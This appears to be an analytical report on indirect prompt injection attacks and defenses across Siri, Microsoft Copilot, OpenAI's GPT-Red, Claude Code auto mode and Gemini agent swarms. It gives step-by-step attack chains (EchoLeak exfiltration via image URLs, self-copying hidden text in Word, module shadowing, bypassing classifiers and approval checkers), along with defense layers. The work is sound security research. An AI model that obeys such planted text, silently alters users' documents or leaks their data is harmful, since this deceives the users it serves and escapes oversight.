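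An app makes its functions available to Siri by describing each one in a standard form, called a schema. Apple attaches risk information to every schema, so developers do not have to rate the risk of their own functions. The talk used the example of an imaginary social network for tea drinkers with a function for deleting photos. A stranger could send one of its users a calendar invitation containing a hidden instruction to delete the user's photos.

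1. The user asks Siri what they have planned this week, and the text of the invitation enters the token stream.
2. The model mistakes the instruction for part of its job and chooses the delete function.
3. Before the function runs, the system looks up its risk information, which marks deletion as destructive.
4. The system combines this with what is happening on the device at the time. If it judges the overall risk to be high, it asks the user to confirm.
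5. The user, who only asked about their week, declines. The function never runs.

Anyone holding a locked phone can talk to Siri, so each schema has a default rule on whether the user must unlock the device first. A developer can make that rule stricter, but an app with a weaker rule will not compile.

Setting a timer is a less obvious risk than deletion, but it is a risk because the model can write a text label for the timer. A planted instruction could make Siri write a second instruction into the label. When the user later asks for a list of timers, Siri reads the label and the attack starts again in a new conversation. Apple's engineers therefore have the system ask for confirmation in some circumstances, but they did not explain which ones.

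Developers who build their own agents with Apple's tools can insert a check that always runs before each tool call and blocks the call if it raises an error. In the tea app, the sample code uses this check to ask the user before ordering tea. But it lets all other tools through, including one that posts to a public feed, which the engineers had just identified as a way to leak data. The sample was only meant to teach one technique, but it shows that a check guaranteed to run gives little protection if the developer forgets to apply it to the right tool.

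Apple treats spotlighting, the marking of untrusted text, as a second layer of defense. That is sensible, since spotlighting barely reduced attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the October 2025 retest. Apple's engineers acknowledged that an attacker could word an injection to cancel the marks, but recommended marking text anyway because it may work better on some models than others. They also suggested removing sensitive details from a text before the model reads it, so that the model cannot leak them.

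The design in the talk is weaker than CaMeL in one important way. CaMeL's planning model never reads outside text, whereas the models in Apple's examples read it before choosing what to do, so an attacker can influence the choice and safety depends on the check that follows. Confirmation works well when the action is absurd, like deleting photos in response to a question about the calendar. It works less well for the redirected message, because the user did ask to send one and may not notice the wrong recipient. Users also approve things they should not, as Anthropic found with its programming agent.

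Apple's engineers told developers that solving indirect prompt injection is "an active research area", and that the best approach for now is to understand how exposed an app is and reduce the risk.

### The April 2026 attack on Apple Intelligence

Apple had released some of its AI. Apple Intelligence, its name for the AI features in its operating systems, includes a small on-device language model that other companies' apps can use. Two filters check the model's input and output and block unsafe content. In April 2026, RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, published an attack that got past both.

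The researchers imagined an app that uses the model to process emails or web pages, some of which an attacker has written. RSAC's *Rotten Apples* describes an attack with two parts. The first was a string of characters, found by an automated search, that made the model drop the app's task and follow the planted instruction. The second disguised the offensive wording to hide it from the filters. For each test, the researchers randomly combined a task, an offensive sentence and a Wikipedia passage to surround the attack. The model produced the attacker's sentence in 76 of 100 tests.

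RSAC did not test Siri AI, which Apple had not yet announced, and its attack did not steal data or take any action. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* warns that attackers might have reached health data or family videos through vulnerable apps, but this would depend on what each app allowed the model to do. RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and more than a million people used such apps, but the figure is very rough because it is based on the number of App Store reviews. RSAC saw no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

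However, 76% may be too low as a measure of prompt injection alone. A test counted as a success only if the model followed the planted instruction and the result also passed the filters. An attacker who only wanted a false but inoffensive summary of an email would not need to disguise anything.

RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025. Apple released protections on 24 March 2026, in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, before RSAC published the details. RSAC wrote only that Apple had hardened the affected systems against this attack, so it is unclear whether the model now resists such attacks in general or Apple just blocked the version RSAC sent.

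### What the delay bought

Siri AI has every part of the lethal trifecta, as Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* pointed out in June 2026. At that time, no independent researchers had tested it outside Apple's demonstrations. There still appears to be no published test of how well the released version resists prompt injection. Apple gave no attack success rate in its announcement or talk, although Anthropic had published several for its browser agent. Nobody outside Apple can therefore say whether Siri AI is safer than earlier agents.

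Siri's design does have some advantages. Siri works through functions that apps have described in advance, so ordinary code can recognize a deletion and stop it. A browser agent clicks on buttons that strangers designed, which makes it harder for code to tell what a click will do. In Apple's demonstration, Siri wrote an invitation and prepared to send it to a group chat. Siri AI may be able to do less than a browser agent, but it can read at least as much, since it draws on the user's messages, email, photos, screen and the web.

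Apple's checks are also on by default, unlike Microsoft's labeling checks and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which is some evidence against the commercial explanation. But Apple's checks are less disruptive than those protections, because they interrupt the user only when an action looks risky, and Anthropic's browser agent already had similar checks in its 2025 pilot.

Apple's result fits the separation explanation fairly well. Its engineers still had no way to make a model reliably ignore planted instructions, so they limited what the model could do after reading them. To judge the evaluation explanation, we would need to know whether Apple used the delay to attack its own product, and it has not published enough about its testing to show that.

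Apple benefited partly from the work of companies that had not waited. Its largest model reportedly derives from Google's Gemini, which Apple licenses for about $1 billion a year, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Scientific American. When Apple presented Siri AI, Willison thought the features finally looked feasible, partly because of that model. If Google had also waited, Apple might have had less to license.

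Apple could also wait because it earns most of its money from devices, and people kept buying iPhones with the old Siri. Federighi told The Wall Street Journal that there was "no need to rush out" with the wrong product just to be first. That is almost the opposite of what Sam Schillace had told his colleagues at Microsoft in 2023. A supporter of the commercial explanation could say that Apple waited because it faced less pressure. But competition may have affected Apple too, since the company promised and advertised the assistant before it worked.

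Apple's delay cannot settle the matter, because the company had so many motives for it. Apple spent an unknown share of the two years on prompt injection, and nobody can compare Siri AI with the version Apple would have released in 2025. A fairer test would need a company that had a working agent, withheld it because of prompt injection, and spent the delay trying to fix the problem. Apple's agent was not working, and the problem was still unsolved when Apple released the replacement.

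## Microsoft Copilot: single attacks fixed, the weakness left open

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, has a longer record under attack than Apple's assistant, which is still too new to have much of one. By July 2026 Microsoft had more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. Microsoft also had plenty of money and an early warning, since Greshake and colleagues had shown in 2023 that its Bing chatbot followed instructions hidden in a web page. Researchers have successfully attacked Copilot several times since, and Microsoft has usually blocked the particular attack they reported.

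### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the startup Aim Security told Microsoft about an attack on Copilot that it named EchoLeak, later registered as CVE-2025-32711. The attacker only had to send an email, which the victim did not have to open. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains the chain, which in outline worked like this:

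1. The attacker sends a long email that touches on many office topics, so that Copilot is likely to find it relevant to some later question.
2. Microsoft's classifier checks the email for prompt injection and lets it through. The instructions read as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mention an AI.
3. The victim asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the victim's mail, files and chats, and puts the attacker's email in the token stream beside internal documents.
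4. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information it has been given and writes it into the address of an image.
5. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but its filter does not recognize the less common notation that the attacker chose.
6. The victim's browser loads images only from approved sites. One of them is a Microsoft Teams service that fetches material from other addresses, so it passes the data to the attacker's server.

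Aim called EchoLeak the first "zero-click" attack on a major AI product, though the victim still had to use Copilot and an ordinary question could be enough. Willison (2025) considered it an extended variant of leaks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. A similar attack worked on Superhuman's email assistant seven months after Aim published.

Microsoft tried a fix in April, found more problems in May and completed the repair on its own servers that month. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that five months was "on the (very) high side". He blamed the delay partly on how new the vulnerability was, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. That is a weak excuse, because planted text had already manipulated Microsoft's chatbot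 two years earlier.

Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers. It runs the service and is in the best position to know, but outsiders cannot verify this. Victims would have had little to report, because the attacker also used the email to tell Copilot not to mention it. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database listed it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

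### What the repair closed

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the case from public information and report that Microsoft began removing the uncommon links and embedded images from outside messages. This closed the route by which the data left. As far as the public record shows, a stranger's email could still enter the model's input alongside private files, and the model could follow instructions in it.

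Microsoft also kept adding features, and some of them created new ways for data to leak. In May 2026, almost a year after EchoLeak became public, Willison's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described an agent that could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain external images, so opening one could leak data. On 24 June, PromptArmor reported another way to get data out of the same agent, and Microsoft had mitigated it by 19 August. Microsoft has also patched CoSnitch, a chain of Copilot flaws found by the security company Varonis, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

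### A Word document that copies its instructions

An attacker who wants to corrupt documents does not need a way to send data out. The Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy demonstrated this with Copilot for Word in *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026).

Suppose an employee downloads a market analysis from a compromised website and gives it to Copilot as a source for a financial report. The analysis contains instructions in small white text on a white background. Word strips the formatting before it passes the text to the model, so the model reads words the employee cannot see. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure in the report. It also copied the instructions into the new document, again in white, and mentioned neither change. When a colleague later uses that report as a source, the attack can repeat, even if the original file is gone.

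The attack does not spread by itself, because each step requires Copilot to draft or edit something with an infected file in its context. But the user doesn't always have to choose that file. According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* (2026), Copilot can find it while searching the user's OneDrive for relevant material.

Microsoft had 144 days between Måløy's report and publication:

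| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms it |
| 3 April | Microsoft releases a new editing feature, which stops Måløy's original wording |
| 9 April | Måløy succeeds with a different task and wording |
| 8 June | Microsoft asks him to delay publication until 15 July |
| 14 July | Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy succeeds again, this time against the newer GPT-5.6 |
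| 28 July | Måløy publishes, with the attack still working |

Måløy withheld his exact wording but decided to publish because customers could not protect themselves from a risk they had never heard of. He wrote that no robust mitigation was available for the broader class of attack.

Microsoft told The Register that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher" and was still strengthening its safeguards. It advised customers to be careful with content from unknown sources and to review what Copilot writes. Its statement and Måløy's are compatible if "the findings" means the specific texts he submitted. The model upgrade may also have made such attacks rarer, since one successful demonstration does not show how often they succeed. But a customer who read only Microsoft's statement could easily have concluded that the problem was fixed.

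### Microsoft's layers of defense

In July 2025, a month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft (2025) called indirect prompt injection an "inherent risk" of modern language models and described two kinds of defense it uses in its products. Probabilistic defenses make an attack less likely to succeed, while deterministic ones guarantee that a particular attack will fail. This division closely matches the one between defenses inside and outside the model.

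| Layer | Position | Against EchoLeak | Against the Word attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the prompt, and spotlighting to mark outside text | Inside | The model obeyed the email | The model obeyed the document |
| A classifier that looks for injections | Inside | Missed the email | Did not stop the reworded text |
| Limits on which files Copilot can read | Outside | Held, but the victim's own files were enough | Held, but the attacker needed no other files |
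| Blocks on links and images | Outside | Failed until Microsoft closed the gaps | Irrelevant, because no data leaves |
| The user's approval | Outside | Copilot did not ask before the image loaded | The user can approve a draft without noticing the changes |

Microsoft did not say which of its products used which technique, so some of the layers inside the model may not have been active in both cases.

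The failure of the link and image blocks counts against a simple version of the separation explanation, which predicts that defenses outside the model will hold. These blocks were ordinary code, and they failed because their rules were incomplete. The filter missed some notations, and the list of approved sites included a service that would fetch anything. Such mistakes are easier to repair for good than a model's errors, because a programmer can close a known gap completely, whereas an attacker can always reword an email to get past the model. But someone still has to find each gap, and Copilot had many features to check.

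Microsoft cannot stop the Word attack simply by blocking the output, because the damage appears in the document the user asked for. Code could compare the color of the text with its background and remove invisible words before the model reads them. This would have stopped the attack as Måløy built it, but Microsoft had apparently not done it by 28 July. An attacker could get around such a filter by putting the instructions in visible text, in an appendix that nobody reads. Code could also check copied figures against the source files, but not every claim in a report.

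### Why the classifier could not settle it

The classifier's failure to catch the attack fits the evaluation explanation well. Ravia wrote that Aim bypassed the classifier easily by addressing the instructions to a person. He also wrote that good collections of real injections for training classifiers are scarce. A tester who reworded attacks in response to the classifier would probably have found the same bypass.

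Microsoft knew about adaptive attackers. It had run a public contest, LLMail-Inject, in which more than 800 people attacked prompt injection defenses and produced over 370,000 prompts. It also wrote that its approach did not depend on blocking every injection. Before the July upgrade, it had already seen Måløy get past one fix by changing his wording. More testing might have shown that the upgrade was not enough, but it would not have given Microsoft a better one to release.

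Måløy's own view is closer to the separation explanation. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, he argues that a model has to read untrusted text to judge whether it is safe, and by then the text has already influenced the judgment. A separate detector has the same problem, because it must be about as capable as the model it protects and can be fooled too.

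The argument explains why a detector offers no guarantee, but detectors can still be useful. A detector cannot edit documents, and an attacker has to fool both it and the main model with the same text. In the October 2025 retest, adding a filter to a trained model helped somewhat. Gruss also blamed the mixture of trusted and untrusted data in one "thought process", and thought that redesigning either the model or the application around it could separate them. His company sold protection for AI applications, so it stood to benefit if the problem looked serious, but his diagnosis matches the NCSC's.

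### Protections left to customers

The Next Web reported in July 2026 that Copilot revenue had risen 60% in a quarter and that Microsoft was planning a "super app" to combine chat, coding and agents. Continued sales fit the commercial explanation, but a company might also keep selling a useful product with a flaw that nobody can fix. Microsoft had a commercial reason to improve security too. Gruss said in 2025 that every Fortune 500 company he knew was "terrified of getting agents to production". The commercial explanation needs evidence that Microsoft had a stronger defense and chose not to use it.

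Another of Måløy's findings, CVE-2026-55145, comes close. He showed that outside emails could make Copilot in Outlook change meeting times in a daily summary, put internal material into a reply to the attacker, or report a cyberattack that was not happening. Microsoft built mitigations that isolate untrusted email before Copilot receives it, but they work only if a customer's administrator turns on a feature that tags messages from external senders, according to the Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability*. An organization that missed the July 2026 advisory could therefore remain exposed.

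Lost utility is unlikely to explain why Microsoft leaves the tags off, because tagging outside mail doesn't make Copilot less useful. Microsoft may have had administrative reasons for not changing every customer's mail settings, and it gains no obvious revenue from leaving the tags off. It also makes some repairs itself. When Måløy showed that a web page could plant a lasting false memory in Copilot, Microsoft fixed the flaw for everyone.

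A more drastic protection became available in August 2026. Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, reports that administrators can now stop Copilot from using external or untrusted emails as source material. The feature is in preview and off by default. Reddy and Gujral had pointed out a year earlier that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. But the restriction also makes Copilot less useful. A salesperson who wants a summary of customers' requests needs Copilot to read outside mail, so many companies would probably switch the restriction off if Microsoft turned it on by default.

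FIDES, Microsoft's system of labels for trusted and private data, might have offered a less drastic solution. In principle, it could have blocked EchoLeak by refusing to send private material to an outside address after the model had read a stranger's email, while still letting Copilot summarize that email. Microsoft listed FIDES as research in July 2025, within months of the attack, but it may not have been ready for a product as large as Copilot. It would have helped less against the Word attack, since a label can mark a report as based on untrusted sources but cannot restore the halved figures.

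Microsoft therefore seems to have had better options against data theft than against corrupted documents. Internal records could show how much of the remaining risk it chose to accept. If engineers had a working version of FIDES for Copilot and managers rejected it to protect sales, that would be the direct evidence the commercial explanation lacks. If the engineers tried it and Copilot could no longer do its job, the separation explanation would account for the decision better. Records of the tests before the July upgrade would also help. The evaluation explanation would be stronger if Microsoft tested only Måløy's old wording, and weaker if it went ahead with the release after reworded attacks had succeeded.

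## GPT-Red, Claude Code and agent swarms: automated attackers in 2026

Microsoft repaired Copilot mostly after outsiders reported attacks. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put much more effort into finding attacks themselves, often using language models as the attackers. The results test whether a model trained against strong adaptive attackers keeps its low failure rate against a better one. The evaluation explanation predicts that it will, but the separation explanation does not.

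By September 2026, one of OpenAI's models was failing against only about one in 500 indirect attacks in the company's own tests. In November, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that, in a third of scenarios, a group of cooperating agents had broken the most robust model they tested.

### How GPT-Red learned to attack

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to find attacks, mainly prompt injections, and keeps for internal use. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies had usually trained models to resist attacks collected from human testers, other models or real incidents. Such collections are small, so a model can learn the patterns in them and still fall for other attacks.

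GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. It then learned through self-play, in which an attacker and the models defending against it train at the same time:

1. The system picks a task, such as a web search, and a model to carry it out, the defender.
2. It picks a place where a stranger could put text, such as an email or a downloaded file, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as stealing a password.
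3. GPT-Red sees the user's latest message and the original content of the email or file. It writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises the text.
4. GPT-Red submits a final version. Ordinary code and other language models check that it changed only what a real attacker could change. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The defender meets the attack in the middle of its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one if it resists and also finishes the user's task.
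6. Training adjusts both models towards whatever earned a reward.

The defender also has to finish the task, because if it were rewarded only for resisting attacks, it could learn to stop work whenever something looked odd.

As the defenders learned to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red had to find another. Early in training it wrote simple commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to imitate the defender's reasoning, and the defender treated the planted text as its own and acted on it. Ye and colleagues had independently found the same weakness in their work on role confusion.

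In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In a run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one model often failed on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular flaws.

The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

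### GPT-Red against people and a vending machine

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on a copy of Gray Swan's public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, while people did in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios.

Much of this advantage came from testing attacks on the target. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could test and revise. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

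GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red developed its attack on a simulation and then used it on the real agent. The attack included false information that made the message seem to come from a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

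### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 after the training

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. It continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The table shows attack success rates. In direct attacks, a user tries to override the developer's rules. The Gray Swan figures are the share of scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded.

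| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct attacks, per attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| GPT-Red's indirect attacks, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's collected indirect attacks, 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The widely quoted figure of 0.05% is therefore a poor guide to how agents perform, because Sol failed about 75 times as often when the attack came in material it was reading. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives slightly lower failure rates against these indirect attacks for the other two versions, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. A month after publishing those results, OpenAI reported a rate about one-eighteenth of Sol's in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

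These are large improvements, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability in GPT-5.6 and no rise in refusals of legitimate requests, whereas StruQ and SecAlign had made models less useful. But OpenAI trained both models against GPT-Red and then tested them with its attacks, so the lowest rates measure resistance to an attacker the models had already trained against.

Less familiar attacks succeeded more often. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded some datasets and all programming tasks from its training, to use as further tests. Across these tests, the model's resistance rose to between just over 50% and 89%. They wrote that "robustness remains far from solved".

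The Gray Swan test is also more independent, since its 1,810 attacks came from competitions earlier in 2026. Even with its safeguards on, Astra failed in one scenario out of twelve within 15 attempts. Nobody wrote those attacks for Astra, so an attacker who adapted to it might succeed more often.

OpenAI ran further tests before it launched dots, personal agents that run on Astra and handle email and other work without waiting for a request. In 100 simulated runs, each agent received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks by a version of GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In another test, GPT-Red revised one email after each failure. It made 2,638 attempts in 100 separate series, and none succeeded.

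However, that is an average of only 26 attempts per series, and even zero failures in 100 series is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. Human testers found problems with how dots handled sensitive information. OpenAI tightened the rules on when an agent must ask the user, which fixed the cases it retested. It launched the product with some known weaknesses because it judged that exploiting them took a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques.

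### PIPETTE and the problem of repeated tricks

In *PIPETTE*, a November 2026 study of much smaller models, He, Wang and colleagues found the same trouble with narrow attacks that OpenAI had early on. They ran two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks, saved every attack that worked, and trained models on each generator's collection. Some models learned by imitating recorded correct behavior, and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker.

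The final test used 40 AgentDojo scenarios and three attacks that were new to the models. Two of the attacks were adaptive, with about 250 tries per scenario. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack did best.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer: attacks collected | PISmith: attacks collected | Success rate after RL-Hammer training | Success rate after PISmith training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
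| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 7,132 | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, imitation | 4,282 | 7,132 | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 1,783 | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 1,671 | 1,783 | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith collected more attacks for both models, yet training on them produced the weaker defense in three of the four tests. Only one of these differences is large, at 19 broken scenarios against 11. The others are one or two scenarios, and for Llama the two collections were almost the same size. The study therefore shows that a bigger collection does not guarantee a better defense, but it is weak evidence that extra attacks weaken the defense. The rates are high because the researchers chose 40 scenarios that simple attacks had already broken on an unprotected Qwen model, as Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding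 the same prompt injection*.

He and colleagues blame repetition for at least part of the gap. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by rewording the trick for each new task. Both generators include a measure meant to keep attacks varied, but it compares wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their generator satisfied this measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

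To compare more than the attacks' wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe the strategy behind each one. They checked how well the strategies collected so far could explain a separate set of attacks. For both generators, this score stopped rising early in training, although the collections kept growing.

Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attacker extra reward for successful attacks not accounted for by known strategies. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, much as RETA does. After this training, adaptive attacks succeeded in 0% to 10% of the same 40 scenarios on three models. The Qwen model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%.

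This result supports the evaluation explanation, because it shows that the choice of attacks used in training can matter a great deal. It also complicates that explanation, because a developer can use adaptive attacks, count thousands of successes and still have tested the model against only a few attack ideas.

### Claude Code's auto mode and Rehberger's attack

Anthropic relied more on a separate checker. In the auto mode of Claude Code, its programming agent, a second model approves or blocks each action in place of the user. Trajectory Labs tested this mode with 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of its 720 attempts on Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 succeeded. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most plans.

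Willison agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every step, but he wanted more independent evidence. He had reason to, given Anthropic's own study of paid testers. The testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode would have blocked 89%, but the other 11% would still have run. The result of zero in 720 therefore depends partly on the main model rarely proposing such commands.

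Less than two weeks after the change, Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode with Opus 5 that he said worked 80% of the time. Claude Code downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran a program that needed a standard Python module. The archive contained a file with the same name as that module, so Python loaded the attacker's file instead. In a few runs, Claude detected the compromise and tried to shut down the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

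A reader on the forum Lobsters objected that this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never obeyed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison accepted the point on 30 August and called the attack a "confused environment attack". If prompt injection means following a stranger's instructions, they are right, and the attack does not contradict the 720 failures. It comes closer to a broader definition, in which outside text turns a model against its user, because Rehberger still had to trick Claude into fetching the archive.

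The distinction matters for the separation explanation, though not to someone whose computer an attacker has taken over. Data did become instructions in this attack, but the mistake was in how Python looks for files, and a model that perfectly separated data from instructions could have made the same download. Rehberger advised running such agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with limited network access and no passwords within reach. Those limits would reduce the damage from either kind of attack.

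The 6,000 failed emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 are also weaker evidence than they look. Fernando Irarrázaval, who ran the challenge on the OpenClaw assistant, had told the model never to reveal passwords or run commands in response to an email. Participants averaged only about three attempts each, and Willison (2026) noted that a more sophisticated approach might still have worked.

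### Sixteen agents against Gemini

Google DeepMind built a more persistent attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) wrote that the standard tests no longer revealed much. For example, when they replayed attacks from Gray Swan's competition, recent Gemini models and some Claude models failed less than 1% of the time.

They wrote 100 new scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker controls text in the booking system's reply. The attack succeeds if the agent then records a particular blood pressure and heart rate in the user's health tracker. The agent has to call the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

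Sixteen agents worked on each scenario, in eight teams of two. Each agent could test up to 20 attacks, for a total of 320. The agents saw how close every attempt had come, posted notes for one another and could look up the best attempts so far. Each team started with a strategy, and most of these strategies came from attacks that had worked on an older Gemini model.

The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt. The attacking agents ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash in the first column of results and on the stronger Gemini 4 Argon in the other two. The last three models are open-weight, so anyone can download them.

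| Defending model | Weaker attacker, 150 tries | Stronger attacker, 150 tries | Stronger attacker, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every weaker attacker, including agents running on the three open-weight models, in at least 96% of scenarios. A company that tested it only against those attackers could reasonably have thought the problem was almost solved. But when a swarm of Argon agents attacked a copy of Argon, it succeeded in 34 scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon's agents converged on promising ideas sooner and were better at making the attacker's action look like a step the user's task required.

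The figures overstate the danger to Google's customers for two reasons. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defenses that Google runs outside the model, and they deliberately chose mostly harmless goals. A model may refuse to send out a password because leaking passwords is harmful, even if it cannot tell who asked. That reason doesn't apply to recording a blood pressure, so the test comes closer to measuring whether the model treats instructions differently depending on their source. Several harmless steps can also combine to cause harm. Even so, a real thief would probably succeed less often than the swarm did.

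In a smaller test with Google's outside defenses on and AgentDojo's more harmful goals, a version of the swarm running on GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. This is only a rough comparison, because that attacker was weaker and had far fewer attempts.

In another respect the main results may understate the danger, because the agents had a fixed list of strategies and could not carry what they learned from one scenario to the next. When Kurakin and colleagues let them do so in a test on Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting from an empty list, the model's resistance to Argon fell from 34% to 5%. They did not publish a result for this test with Argon as the defender. They also tested no OpenAI or Anthropic model, so nobody knows whether GPT-6 Astra would resist the attacks better.

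### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A rate per attempt can sound reassuring when an attacker has hundreds of attempts. If each one succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Anthropic reported that a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in one set of tests. The formula then gives 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or 38%, for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates were lower:

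| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured | If 37% of scenarios never fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% | 63% |

Most of the gap probably exists because some scenarios are much harder to break than others, as in Gray Swan's competition. The 4.7% is an average, and extra attempts achieve little in a scenario the attacker has already broken or has almost no chance of breaking. The last column is a made-up illustration in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. It almost reproduces the measurements, though the real chances surely vary more smoothly. The hard scenarios may also be breakable with a method the attackers did not try, or with thousands of attempts instead of a hundred.

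Attempts can also resemble one another. If an attacker keeps rewording a trick that the model detects, the hundredth attempt adds little to the first. He and colleagues found the same problem in training data.

A system card Anthropic published in February 2026 shows the same flattening. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate would have passed 78.6% within ten attempts. Safeguards lowered the rate for 200 attempts to 57.1%.

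An attacker that learns from its failures can succeed more often as it continues. OpenAI found that an attacker that revised its text after each failure succeeded more often than one that made the same number of separate attempts. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the swarm's first 150 attempts broke 13 scenarios and the next 170 broke another 21, where a steady pace would have added about 15. If every scenario had a fixed chance of breaking per attempt, successes would have become rarer, because the easiest scenarios would break first. With only 100 scenarios, some of the increase could be chance, but it suggests that the agents were improving as they went.

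A reported success rate should therefore come with the number of attempts allowed and the strength of the attacker. GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% per attempt and Gemini 4 Argon's 34% after 320 attempts may be closer than they look.

### Near zero until a better attacker arrives

OpenAI provides the best support for the evaluation explanation. Once the company trained its models against attackers that adapted, attack success rates fell quickly. OpenAI credits the training and mentions no new architecture. A smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues showed that training on fixed attacks had held models back. Defenders trained through self-play improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against a fixed attacker.

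The same explanation also predicts that success rates will stay low against new attackers, but Gemini 4 Argon's rose when the attacker was as capable as the model. Until then, it had looked almost unbreakable. Dots have not yet faced an equally hard test. In OpenAI's published trials, the attacker had about 26 attempts per series, less than a tenth as many as the swarm had. A fairer comparison would use a swarm running on GPT-6 Astra to attack the same model hundreds of times. If the model still resisted the attacks, the case for the evaluation explanation would be much stronger.

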